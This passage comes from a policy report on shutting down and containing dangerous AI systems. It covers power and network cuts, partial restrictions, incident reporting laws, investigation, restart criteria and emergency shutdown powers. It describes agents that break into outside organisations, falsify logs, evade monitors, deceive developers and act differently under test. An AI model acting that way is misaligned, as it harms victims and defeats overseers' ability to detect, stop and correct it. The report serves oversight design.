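Colgan and colleagues think that authorities would most want a power cut when a moderately dangerous system runs on identifiable machines and no developer can stop it. In their example, a mid-sized firm licenses a frontier model, adapts it for commercial cyber operations, and runs it in rented space at a shared data centre. The licence gives the original developer no control over the resulting agent. Over several weeks the agent gets into a few hundred organisations, including hospitals and utilities, and extracts payments disguised as consulting fees, while feeding the firm false logs. Nobody has a complete list of its credentials. By the time anyone notices, the first three rungs have failed.

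The data centre's operator could still shut off the firm's machines. This is the best option left, because the operator's staff can reach the batteries and generators as well as the servers. But the operator might be unwilling, unreachable or itself compromised, and a court order to compel it takes time. Shutting down the whole building would also switch off every other tenant's machines, so the operator needs an accurate record of which machines belong to whom.

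Cutting the building's network connections means reaching every internet carrier that serves it, the exchanges where carriers' networks meet, and the owner of the site. A single missed connection leaves the agent online. Colgan and colleagues judge that the legal powers to order a disconnection are ill-suited, untested or both. Disconnection leaves the machines on, which helps investigators, but it also lets the agent keep working inside the building.

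Data centres have batteries and generators, so cutting the grid supply would not stop them immediately. Backup power kept data centres running in two recent events when their grid connection was severed. *US Energy Dept tells data centers to use backup generators during heatwave* (Hale, 2026) reports that in July the department told East Coast data centres to switch to their generators, which left more grid power for residents' air conditioning. After a power cut, authorities would have to wait for the fuel to run out or send people in to shut the generators down. Anyone who can get in to do that can also switch off the servers, which is the fourth rung.

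The delay is also dangerous. Heatmap's *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug* (2026) points out that the rules for the US grid were not written for this kind of urgent disconnection, and that an agent might copy itself elsewhere while officials waited for a court. Grid operators also have to balance supply and demand continuously, and suddenly losing a customer that uses as much power as a city can disturb the supply to everyone nearby. Colgan and colleagues call a power cut "at best a weak backstop", and the generators alone would make it one even if the law allowed an instant order.

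### Partial measures and the people who depend on a service

A developer can restrict a service without switching it off, by limiting who uses it, which tools the agents have, or how fast they may act. After the July incident, OpenAI paused frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. It restored a more limited way of executing code fairly quickly, then examined each kind of work separately before letting it resume. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a similar, earlier case during internal use of another model. The company paused access after the model misbehaved, then restored limited access with monitoring of whole sequences of actions and more control for users.

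Restricting users works better against misuse than against loss of control, where no user is directing the harm. Removing tools does more, because an agent that can only write text for a person to read cannot log in to anything. Slowing agents down mainly gives people more time to respond. If a developer limited the 700 agents in the calculation to one action a minute, they could take 21,000 actions during the half-hour of deciding, instead of 126,000. Software could impose that limit as soon as an alert arrives, before anyone has decided what to do, and a false alarm would cause very little disruption. But a slowed agent can still do serious damage in a few well-chosen actions.

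The FAA routinely uses partial stops. In a ground stop, it holds departing flights at their airports, while aircraft already in the air continue and land because they cannot stop mid-flight.

Shutting down an AI service in steps can be less disruptive for some of its customers than stopping it all at once. A hospital might use agents to order supplies and draft discharge letters. If the developer removes only the agents' ability to place orders, staff can order by hand while the agents keep drafting letters. If the developer switches off the whole model without warning, both jobs stop at once in every hospital that uses it. Ordinary software has already caused a similar disruption. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. Hospitals postponed procedures and airlines cancelled thousands of flights.

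A developer can reduce this harm by keeping a list of customers who can't lose the service suddenly and having an older, unaffected model ready for them. Those customers also need a manual procedure that their staff have practised. These preparations make the developer more likely to act, since a company that knows a stop will harm patients has a legitimate reason to delay. Protecting revenue is a less legitimate reason, but If Anyone Builds It's *Can we just pull the plug?* argues that companies are reluctant to give it up, and that they have found reasons to dismiss earlier warning signs. Partial measures make it easier to act early, although a developer could also use them to put off stopping the system completely when it should.

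### Whether kill switches are oversold

Powerful AI systems run across many computers, so there is no single plug to pull, and developers are experimenting with layers of controls, according to Axios. President Trump has described the remedy for a misbehaving robot as "a little gear. Boom," but the proposed AI Kill Switch Act doesn't require a physical switch. Representative Ted Lieu, one of its sponsors, has in mind a procedure for disabling or throttling the technical processes behind a rogue system, according to DW.

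Some critics think even this is too optimistic. *Can't we just unplug it?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, says that for AI systems that gain abilities very quickly, faster shutdown of servers or data centres is perhaps "a minor palliative", because people may not notice how powerful a system has become until it is too late. This is a fair objection to relying on speed. Companies took months to find some of the 2026 incidents, which supports the objection, although those systems were far less dangerous.

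Washington Examiner's *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026), an opinion piece, claims that a mandatory switch would cause a disaster. That seems overstated, but a switch does create a new way to cause harm. Anyone who can disable Control Room can halt OpenAI's research, because the engines refuse everything when it fails. That design is right for research, but in a service that hospitals use around the clock, it would let an attacker cut them all off. A developer should have a fallback ready before adopting it there.

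The reply to the critics is that several imperfect stopping points can still be worth having. If three stopping points each fail one time in five, and the failures are independent, all three will fail once in 125 times. The incidents of 2026 give this some support. In July the victim cut off access before the developer knew it was involved, and in September a manual stop worked, though slowly, after the automatic one had failed. OpenAI has since added blocking controls at two independent layers.

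The weak part of that calculation is its assumption that the stopping points fail independently. Colgan and colleagues list four ways in which the upper rungs can fail: the developer is unwilling to act, the developer is unable to act, its own systems are compromised, or people cannot agree in time that they have lost control. A capable system could cause all four by deceiving or coercing the people in charge and falsifying what their monitors show. If one stolen administrator account can disable all three stopping points, they give no more protection against that theft than a single one would.

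The NRC's design rules require reactors to have two independent systems for controlling the nuclear reaction, built on different principles, so that one fault is unlikely to disable both. An AI developer could apply the rule by giving its hosting company the ability to disconnect the cluster using the host's own staff, passwords and network logs.

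## Reporting, investigating and deciding on a restart

After stopping its agents, a developer has to copy the evidence from the affected machines before wiping and rebuilding them to resume work. Wiping removes anything the agents left behind, but it also destroys the record of what they did. The developer also has to warn the owners of any systems the agents entered, before the owners' own records expire.

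### Saving the evidence and warning victims

Practice 5 of the federal *Key Practices* covers evidence. According to National Law Review, the agencies want developers to keep the model's weights, the checkpoints (copies of the weights saved during training), the environments the AI agents worked in, and the network logs. They also want a record of actions that the controls blocked. A blocked attempt may be the earliest sign of what an agent was trying to do. The logs need time stamps, protection against tampering, and enough detail for an investigator to reconstruct each agent's steps and reasoning.

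A developer can't do most of this after an incident. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, a law firm's guide, explains that the early signs of a serious incident are often scattered across systems, and that many are lost or overwritten by the time the developer learns of it. But participants in NIST's May workshop saw a tension between preserving prompts and outputs for investigators and protecting the sensitive information in them, MeriTalk reports. For example, if an agent has copied a hospital's files, its transcript contains patients' details. A reasonable compromise is to encrypt the full record, let only investigators open it, and set a date for deleting it.

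Investigators have to check the AI systems' output. The agencies want people to verify the key facts, and they want any AI used for cross-checking to come from a different model family, since a closely related model might share the misbehaving model's faults. They also ask developers to check whether similar agents were involved or whether their controls failed in the same way.

Under Practice 8, the developer notifies everyone whose systems the agents compromised or exploited, including those whose systems the agents only passed through to reach another target. It also gives the victims' response teams timelines and transcripts. Speed matters because companies often keep logs for only 90 days, as the Mitiga founder points out in TechRadar. A victim who hears on day 84 has six days to save the logs from the day of the break-in. Google took four months to confirm its model's May break-ins,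 about a month longer than such logs would have lasted.

The federal practices tell developers to revoke the credentials they control, but only the victim can cancel access that an agent obtained inside the victim's systems. The first warning can therefore be very short. It should give the dates, accounts and addresses the agent used, and the explanation can follow weeks later.

### Reporting deadlines

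The federal practices call for developers to meet any legal reporting duties that apply, and then to voluntarily share details of control incidents and near-misses with NIST and the National Security Agency. Binding deadlines come from state and EU law. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect on January 1, 2027. The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the AI Office, as the European Commission (2025) notes in draft guidance. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out a voluntary way to comply.

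Ortega (2025), in *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, proposes a stricter rule for the United States, modelled partly on nuclear and aviation practice. The last three rows of the table give the NRC's existing rules for nuclear plants.

| Rule | What triggers a report | Who must hear | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | "Critical safety incident" | State Office of Emergency Services | 15 days from discovery |
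| New York, RAISE Act | "Critical safety incident" | An office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours from determining that it happened, or from having reason to believe so |
| Both state laws | Critical safety incident with an imminent risk of death or serious injury | A suitable authority, such as the police | 24 hours from discovery |
| EU code of practice | Serious incident | AI Office | 2 days for disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm, all from becoming aware |
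| Ortega's proposal | Any event that weakens a claim in the developer's safety argument | A US government agency | Immediately, and at most 24 hours from discovery |
| NRC | Emergency, or departure from the plant's technical specifications to protect the public | NRC | 1 hour |
| NRC | Shutdown that the specifications require, or a planned press release about safety | NRC | 4 hours |
| NRC | Serious degradation of the plant's main safety barriers | NRC | 8 hours |

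New York's deadline is shorter than California's and harder to put off. A developer in California could argue that it hadn't "discovered" an incident until its investigation was over, while in New York the 72 hours start once the developer knows enough to form a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred. But New York's penalty applies to developers with annual revenues above $500 million, and the maximum for a first violation is $1 million, or 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue for the smallest of them.

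The bigger weakness of the state laws is their narrow definition of an incident. New York recognises four kinds of critical safety incident, and only the fourth can include an event that did no harm. The first two, stealing or tampering with a model's weights and losing control of a model, count only if somebody dies or is injured. The third is harm from a "catastrophic risk", which means a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk, but this doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to bring out such behaviour. National Law Review gives a similar list for California.

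NIST's thinking has moved away from requiring that an incident cause harm. At the May workshop, *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026) proposed a category of incidents in which an AI system's development, use or malfunction caused harm. But the control incidents that the agencies defined in October need not affect anyone outside the company.

Ortega would also require developers to report incidents that harmed no one. Before releasing a frontier model, a developer would write a "national security case". This is a form of safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. One claim might be that the model can't help a technically skilled person with no security training find and exploit software flaws. If a customer with that background then used the model to do so, this would weaken the claim, and the developer would have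 24 hours to report the incident, even if no one was harmed. The agency could then coordinate an emergency containment, investigate the cause, and require every relevant developer to fix the same weakness.

An advantage of this definition is that developers would work out in advance what they must report. But a developer that makes vague claims would have less to report, so somebody would have to reject vague safety cases. The definition could also produce too many reports, since any new research finding might slightly weaken some claim. Apollo Research, where Ortega wrote the paper, acknowledges the risk of unnecessary alarms but thinks the definition avoids it.

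The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has experience of this problem. Its *Reporting Requirements for Nuclear Power Reactors and Independent Spent Fuel Storage Installations* (2000) cut back reports of events with little or no safety significance. According to its guidance, the NRC reserves immediate reports for events where it may have to act to protect the public, or where it needs accurate information to respond to public concern. AI regulators could combine Ortega's broad trigger with graded deadlines, so that a developer reports an agent on a third party's server within hours and a slightly weakened claim in a monthly summary.

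### Testing the deadlines on the Medicare portal case

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent opened public and non-public files linked to an older data portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. iTnews reported that the incident also affected other federal and state data repositories. By the Mitiga founder's count, OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after the breach. The public learned of it in late September.

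If OpenAI had noticed the breach on the day it happened and all these rules had covered it, Ortega's deadline would have passed on day 1, New York's on day 3, the EU's on day 5 or 15, and California's on day 15. But probably none of them would have made OpenAI tell Australia. New York's law was not yet in force, and reading files on a data portal falls far short of both states' thresholds. The breach might count as serious under the EU code, although Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act GPAI Model Obligations in Force* says the code leaves the criteria for reporting open. Even then, OpenAI would report to an office in Brussels. Ortega's proposal covers only models that the public can already use, and the Mitiga founder lists the Medicare breach among incidents in training or testing. Ortega says developers could in principle write national security cases for models used internally too.

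All four deadlines also start when the developer discovers the incident or becomes aware of it. If OpenAI had found the breach on day 83, it could have reported it the next day and met even the 24-hour limit. A shorter deadline would therefore not speed up detection, and it might discourage a company from looking. Legislators could require developers to review the logs of every high-risk run within, say, a week. Such reviews can find incidents, as Anthropic found its break-ins by reviewing old test runs.

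Australian ministers have responded by proposing an AI safety regulator that could impose significant penalties, and a duty on frontier developers to disclose incidents rapidly. They haven't yet set a deadline in hours. For a case like this one, it matters more that the duty covers breaches without injuries, applies before a model's release, and requires the developer to tell the victim as well as the regulator. In the US, a Senate bill would require large AI suppliers to the Pentagon to report security incidents within 72 hours, according to The Vanguard USA.

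### How aviation investigates

After the government receives an incident report, someone still has to find out why the incident happened. Aviation regulators leave much of this work to other institutions.

In the US, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates civil aviation accidents and determines their probable cause. Congress separated it completely from the Department of Transportation in a 1974 law, because an accident may be partly the fault of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which belongs to that department. The NTSB can't make rules, but it issues recommendations that the department must answer in writing within 90 days. After two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, the NTSB recommended that the FAA revisit its assumptions about how pilots react to several alarms at once. Engineers from the manufacturer and the airline take part in investigations because they know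 the aircraft best, but the NTSB directs them, excludes their companies' lawyers and insurers, and decides the cause itself.

Accidents are rare, so aviation also collects reports of near-misses. In 1974 an airliner hit a mountain near Washington after its crew misunderstood an approach instruction. Another airline's crew had made the same mistake six weeks earlier and survived, but the warning had not spread beyond their company. The FAA set up a reporting scheme the next year, but pilots were wary of confessing to the agency that could take away their licences. So the FAA arranged for NASA, which has no power over pilots, to run the scheme. NASA removes identifying details before it shares a report. The FAA can't use the reports to punish anyone, unless they concern accidents or crimes. It also waives the penalty for an inadvertent violation if the pilot reported it within ten days and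 meets a few other conditions.

The third device is an international rule. Under Annex 13 to the Convention on International Civil Aviation, the sole purpose of an accident investigation is to prevent accidents, not to assign blame or liability. The annex also gives special protection to cockpit recordings and witness statements. Police and courts can still pursue those responsible, but in separate proceedings. US law similarly keeps the NTSB's conclusions about the cause out of lawsuits for damages, but allows the factual evidence.

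### What an AI investigator would need

An investigator of AI incidents would need the legal powers to order a developer to preserve evidence on the first day, read the complete logs, question staff, and publish its findings without the developer's consent. METR and Redwood had none of these powers when they investigated the Hugging Face incident.

The agency would also need to run the model. Ortega proposes giving it extensive "black-box" access, which means giving the model tasks and observing the output, and some "white-box" access to the model's inner workings. Existing tools can't reliably explain why a model produced a particular output, so Ortega wants white-box access mainly to speed up the black-box work. Neither kind of access requires the investigator to take away a copy of the weights, which could be stolen. The investigator could work on an isolated machine at the developer's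 site, as long as the developer's staff couldn't alter the model or the logs during the tests.

Three kinds of body could investigate incidents. NIST's AI centre has technical expertise and doesn't regulate developers, but they work with it voluntarily. Private evaluators such as METR have shown that they can do the work, but only when a company gives them access. A new board modelled on the NTSB could have the necessary powers, though Congress would have to create it and it would compete with developers for staff. The board looks like the best option for serious incidents, and it could borrow specialists from the other two. Its workload could be manageable, since companies disclosed about 15 incidents that reached outsiders between July and October.

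Ortega would give one agency the power both to investigate and to require fixes, which is faster than waiting for a regulator to respond to recommendations. But the investigative role is modelled on the NTSB and the rule-making role on the FAA, and merging them loses the benefit of keeping them separate. If the agency had accepted a weak safety case, it would be investigating its own mistake.

Confidential reporting of near-misses is harder to transfer to AI. NASA can keep a pilot anonymous among many thousands, but there are only a handful of frontier developers, so a few technical details could reveal which one a report came from. The scheme could still help an engineer who notices agents exchanging odd messages and doesn't trust their manager to act. Members of the public can already report critical safety incidents confidentially through the portal on Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier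 Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page, but near-misses don't qualify. The scheme would need to be run by a body that can't punish developers, with a legal guarantee that regulators won't use the reports against those who file them.

Companies will also worry about lawsuits. Lawyers writing in National Law Review note that the federal practices don't address legal privilege, and they advise companies to conduct investigations under a lawyer's direction where appropriate, so that the findings can stay confidential. This is sensible for each company, but if all of them do it, they will learn less from one another. A rule for AI modeled on Annex 13 would require developers to hand over transcripts and staff interviews for a safety investigation, and would protect that material in return.

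The rule wouldn't prevent victims from suing or stop prosecutors from gathering their own evidence, but it would make some cases harder to prove. Victims may object that this lets the company escape responsibility, and Hugging Face and Australia have good reason to want to know who was responsible and who should pay. Making those cases harder to prove still seems acceptable if engineers would otherwise say nothing.

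### Evidence for a restart

Practice 7 covers the restart. According to National Law Review, the agencies want developers to rebuild from verified versions of the weights, the harness and the tool settings, and to patch or report every flaw the agent exploited. Before restarting, developers should confirm that the monitors, logs, network and permission limits, and shutdown mechanisms work. They should show that the strengthened controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying it. They should then record the decision and the risk they are accepting.

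Choosing the verified version of the weights can be hard. If the behaviour developed gradually during training, last week's checkpoint may already contain it, and the developer may have to go back months and lose the work done since.

Training can also hide the behaviour it is meant to remove. If the developer lowers the agent's score whenever the monitor catches it contacting outsiders, training favours agents that don't contact outsiders, but also agents that contact them without the monitor noticing. The alarms stop in either case. The agencies therefore recommend "training-safe recovery", which means repairing the model in ways that neither reinforce the bad behaviour nor make it harder to detect. One precaution is to keep a second monitor that has no influence on the scores and check whether it still detects any contact.

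A replay shows whether the monitors would recognise the same sequence of actions, but an agent given the same task again may act differently. So the developer should also run fresh agents on similar tasks in an isolated environment and count the breaches. If it sees none in *n* independent runs, it can be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below about 3/*n*. After 3,000 clean runs, the rate could still be as high as one in 1,000, which would mean 30 breaches among 30,000 agents. Increasing the number of clean runs to 30,000 would lower that upper limit to three breaches. These figures are optimistic if agents influence each other, as they did in July, or behave better when they recognise a test.

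Brackwater AI, the fictional developer with four severity levels, could set the restart conditions in the table below. Each level also requires the evidence listed in the rows above it.

| Level | Evidence required | Who signs |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Silent monitor, or repeated attempts to reach unapproved addresses | Cause known, monitor working | Duty safety officer, under criteria that leadership approved in advance |
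| 2. Canary touched, or unintended messages between agents | Replay triggers the alarm and the stop | Head of safety |
| 3. Outsider's system reached, or unauthorised credentials held | Machines rebuilt, victim warned, fresh agents tested in isolation | Chief executive and an outside reviewer |
| 4. Weights outside approved storage, or a stop order that failed | Every known copy of the weights traced, independent investigator's findings on the cause | Chief executive and a public authority |

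The federal practices require only that senior leadership be satisfied with the risk. That is a weak safeguard after a serious incident, because the company loses money every day its training runs are idle, and the people judging the repair may be the ones who missed the problem. OpenAI resumed its July tests on its own staff's judgement, and the attack on Hugging Face began within a week. An outside reviewer might have made the same mistake, but one with no stake in the tests would have had more reason to ask what the agents' messages meant before agreeing to a restart.

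Nuclear plants need outside approval to restart only after serious problems. After an ordinary automatic shutdown, the operator can usually restart the reactor once it has done its own review. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that corrosion had eaten almost all the way through the steel lid of the reactor vessel. The plant stayed shut for two years, until the NRC approved a restart.

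Requiring outside approval after every incident would give developers a strong reason to call each incident a near-miss. Brackwater's table reduces that temptation by letting the company handle the two lower levels without outside approval, but a developer could still grade a Level 3 event as Level 2. The outside reviewer should therefore be able to read the logs of a sample of lower-level incidents and change their grades.

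## Who may order a shutdown

If a developer refuses to stop a dangerous system, or no longer can, a containment plan depends on whether a public official can lawfully order someone else to act, and on who can overrule that official. US nuclear and aviation regulators have had such emergency powers for decades. For AI, the US government has so far relied on a power from export law.

### Emergency orders in nuclear and aviation

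The NRC normally gives a plant's owner the chance of a hearing before an order takes effect. It can make the order effective immediately if it finds that public health, safety or interest requires this, or that the owner broke the rules wilfully. In March 1987 it ordered the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania to shut down after learning that control-room operators had been sleeping on duty, although no accident had occurred. The plant stayed shut for two years.

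The owner normally has 20 days to demand a hearing before a panel of the NRC's own administrative judges. It can also ask the panel to suspend the order before the hearing, on the ground that the order rests on "mere suspicion, unfounded allegations, or error". The plant stays shut in the meantime. After the NRC's final decision, the owner has 60 days to challenge it in a federal court of appeals.

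The FAA can issue orders without notice when it believes an emergency threatens aviation safety. It used this power to ground the Boeing 737 MAX on March 13, 2019. Anyone with a substantial interest in such an order has 60 days to challenge it in a federal court of appeals.

If the FAA instead suspends the certificate of a pilot or an airline with immediate effect, review is much faster. The holder has 48 hours to ask the NTSB, the independent accident board, whether there is an emergency, and the NTSB must answer within five days. If it finds no emergency, it puts the order on hold until it decides the full appeal, which it must do within 60 days.

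This last procedure is the best model for AI, because a separate agency quickly checks the claim of an emergency. But a frontier AI developer needs no federal licence, so an official who wants to stop one has to look for some other law. Nobody can run a reactor or an airline without permission from the NRC or the FAA, so those agencies already know who is in charge and can suspend that permission.

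### Cutting the power lawfully

Colgan and colleagues conclude that if the government decided tomorrow that it had to stop an escaped AI system by cutting its power, neither federal nor state officials could do so quickly within the law. Some of their reasons are practical, such as backup generators and the difficulty of finding the right building, and others are legal and institutional.

The main federal emergency power over electricity is section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act. It lets the Energy Department order the "temporary" connection of power plants or transmission lines during a war or an emergency, as *The President and the Power Grid*, a Michigan Law Review article, explains. It wasn't written for disconnecting customers, and using it that way would stretch its meaning. Grid operators don't have clear authority to disconnect customers either. PJM Interconnection, the largest operator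 in the US, says it has no authority to curtail power to data centres, according to a Reuters report reposted by Slashdot.

The legal authority to disconnect the network is similarly uncertain. The Communications Act lets the president close wire communication facilities after proclaiming a state or threat of war. No president has used that power on the internet, and a rogue commercial AI agent may not count as a threat of war.

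If the companies involved won't act voluntarily, Colgan and colleagues think the realistic option is to go to court. A judge can order a data centre's operator to switch off particular machines, and can do so quickly if the government has its evidence ready. In April 2011 a federal judge issued a temporary restraining order that let the FBI take over the servers controlling Coreflood, a large network of infected computers, and command the malicious software on those computers to stop running. The government already knew which servers it wanted in that case, but if an AI agent has been falsifying its logs, finding the machines could take longer than getting the order.

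The finding applies mainly to moderately dangerous systems. Colgan and colleagues accept that officials might quickly disregard the legal obstacles in a civilisational emergency. Most cases officials are likely to face would be much less serious, and an official who is unsure of the law will probably hesitate.

### The export-control order of June 2026

Officials have a quicker way to stop a model if its developer obeys orders. On June 12, 2026, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department telling it to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, its newest and most powerful models, for all foreign nationals, including those on its own staff. Anthropic couldn't reliably sort its users by nationality, so within hours it had switched off both models for everyone. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) calls the effect a global kill switch and says this was the first time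 the government had enforced export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that it now needs a licence for certain exports. The department doesn't have to consult the public first. The letter was secret until Bloomberg published it four days later. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the letter relied on a rule about military-intelligence uses by users from listed countries, such as Russia and China, yet restricted all foreign nationals. The letter also didn't identify the military-intelligence uses the models made possible.

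It isn't clear that answering a user's question is an export. The user gets a reply but never sees the model's weights or source code, and Commerce has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside the export rules. The department could argue that a foreign developer can train its own model on a large number of replies to copy the original's abilities. But the rule on releases to foreigners inside the US excludes compiled software, even though people can reverse-engineer it with enough work. The Harvard essay calls the order's legal backing "novel and uncertain". Rozenshtein finds it plausible on its face, though he notes that the House passed a bill in January to bring remote access under export controls, apparently because it thought existing law did not cover it.

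The two sides also disagreed about the facts, and nobody outside the dispute was responsible for deciding who was right. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said a trusted partner had found a way around Fable's safeguards that could make a cyber weapon work, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the method was narrow and had turned up only a few minor software flaws, which the government already knew about and other companies' public models could also find.

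Critics objected most to this lack of a neutral process. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*, an opinion piece, calls export control the "fastest and least answerable instrument" available, and notes that ten days earlier the White House had chosen a voluntary system for reviewing new models. Export-control decisions are harder to contest in court because Congress has exempted them from the usual procedure for challenging federal agencies. The company Legion Legaltech sued anyway on June 23, but Commerce withdrew the order a week later.

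The withdrawal was as hard to interpret as the order. The letter of June 30 ended the restrictions after 18 days, stating that a licence was "no longer required" (Cyber Security News, 2026). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the government had spent two weeks ensuring the model's "alignment" with US interests (Fortune, 2026). Other developers could not learn from this what would trigger another order or how to get it lifted. The R Street Institute asks whether the government can now stop a model every time somebody reports a vulnerability, which is a fair question because all software has vulnerabilities.

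Stopping the models also hurt the cyber defenders who had been using them, according to CEPA, a foreign-policy think tank. That harm may have been justified if Sacks was right about the danger. The order showed that an official can stop a frontier model in an afternoon, but it worked only because Anthropic complied and still controlled its models. Anthropic itself said the government should be able to block unsafe models through a statutory process that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts.

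### The European Commission's powers

The European Union has a process in law for ordering a shutdown. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents and test a model itself, with access to the source code if necessary. If a test raises "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk, the Commission can require the provider to reduce that risk. It can also restrict a model, withdraw it from the market or recall it where it considers this necessary and appropriate. It can fine a company that disobeys up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

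The company normally gets at least ten working days to respond before the Commission acts, though the Commission can shorten this in urgent cases. The company can challenge the Commission's decision in the EU's courts, but the decision stays in force unless a judge suspends it.

This is much more predictable than a secret letter, but it would be slow in an emergency if the Commission had to test the model first. It also covers only the European market, so a recall would leave the model running in the rest of the world. The AI Act generally exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on sale, so the Commission probably couldn't have ordered OpenAI to stop its July tests.

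### China's chain of command

China handles AI incidents through the system it uses for earthquakes and epidemics. Its Emergency Response Law divides the work into prevention, early warning, response and recovery. Local governments deal with smaller events and pass larger ones to higher levels of government, and the State Council, the national cabinet, takes charge of the most serious. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) reports that the national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security among the areas that need monitoring. Separate guidelines for companies sort AI incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity.

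Chinese officials also have broader powers than American ones. The Cybersecurity Law lets the authorities restrict communications in a particular area during a major security incident, if the State Council approves. Early in 2026, when the AI agent OpenClaw spread rapidly through Chinese companies and local governments, central regulators moved quickly to restrict it at state-owned enterprises and government agencies. Officials warned that the agent might misunderstand an instruction and delete emails or production data. In the US, each company that used the agent would have decided for itself whether to restrict it.

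However, little restrains officials who misuse these powers. The Communist Party leads China's courts, so a developer has little hope of overturning an emergency order. After riots in Xinjiang in 2009, the authorities cut off most internet access there for about ten months.

Officials in a clear chain of command also need information about what to act on. Zhang and colleagues find that China's AI rules mainly concern content and ordinary security, and they cite a survey in which only three of 13 Chinese developers had published the results of risk tests. They recommend that regulators require tests for catastrophic risks and require developers to commit in advance to safeguards for each dangerous ability. Without those tests, the State Council might not learn about a dangerous model in time, even if it has all the authority it needs.

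### The American proposals

Several proposals would replace the improvised order of June with a law written for AI.

| Proposal | Trigger | Who decides | Speed | Review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act (House) | Outside testing, unintended conduct that causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in damage, interference with a shutdown, concealment from monitors, or loss of control | Secretary of Homeland Security, after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence | No hearing first, and an appeal does not pause the order | The secretary within days, then a federal appeals court |
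| AI Emergency Button Act (Senate) | The company's own judgement | Developer | Up to the company | No government order to review |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of over $1 billion in damage | Federal government, with a judge's approval | Once the judge agrees | Before the stop |

California's approach is at an earlier stage. Governor Gavin Newsom signed an executive order in September telling state agencies to study how to persuade or require developers to build shutdown mechanisms, according to Világgazdaság's *Piros gombot akarnak az AI-hoz, Amerikában már törvénybe is foglalnák* (2026). The order does not yet give anyone the power to stop a model.

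Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. The bill might not have covered that incident. The US House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) counts an incident only if it happens outside "red-teaming or other structured testing", and OpenAI's agents were taking a test. A government lawyer could argue that breaking into another company's servers is not part of a test, but the bill should settle the point. The bill also applies only to companies that earn at least $500 million a year from the technology and offer it to others. The mid-sized firm in Colgan and colleagues' example, which loses control of an agent in rented space, would probably earn less than that.

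The order can also come late. The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) describes a power to stop systems that "can cause catastrophic harm", but the bill requires the secretary to determine first that an incident "has occurred". The trigger is otherwise very loose, because loss of control includes a system acting against its operator's instructions in any "high-stakes context", with no minimum harm. AI systems disobey instructions fairly often, so a secretary who wanted to stop a particular company could probably find a qualifying incident.

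Such a secretary would face little independent review at first. The company has 48 hours to ask for reconsideration, and the answer is due within five days, the same periods as in the FAA's certificate cases. But the secretary reviews the secretary's own order, and not answering counts as a refusal. The company can then go to a federal appeals court in Washington, which has no deadline to rule. The order has no expiry date, and disobeying it can cost $20 million a day. But the bill requires the company to preserve the model's weights, so a mistaken shutdown is easier to reverse.

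Senator John Kennedy's Emergency Button Act avoids political misuse by leaving the switch with the developers. Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports that Kennedy asked the Senate to pass it by unanimous consent on September 16 and Senator Rand Paul objected. Paul worried that an open-ended requirement would reach search engines and medical software. He proposed a committee to study the question, which Kennedy rejected as a further delay. Paul's worry is reasonable, but a clear threshold for which models the law covers would address most of it. A bigger weakness is that the bill does nothing about a developer that refuses to use the switch.

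Anthropic confirmed on October 16 that it was circulating its draft among lawmakers. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*, the government could act on an imminent risk before anyone is hurt, but it would have to convince a judge first. The threshold is high, and probably none of the incidents companies have disclosed in 2026 would have met it. The draft would also override some state laws, including California's. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called it "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a House bill that would let the commerce secretary suspend development posing an "imminent catastrophic risk". Anthropic has an obvious interest in making shutdown orders difficult, but it also has direct experience of a badly designed one from June.

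None of these bills had become law when Congress left for the elections of November 3. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) described significant action before the elections as unlikely. The outgoing Congress can still pass the bills in the weeks after the vote, but any it doesn't pass will lapse when the new Congress convenes on January 3, 2027, and their sponsors would have to reintroduce them.

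### Delay, abuse and a time limit

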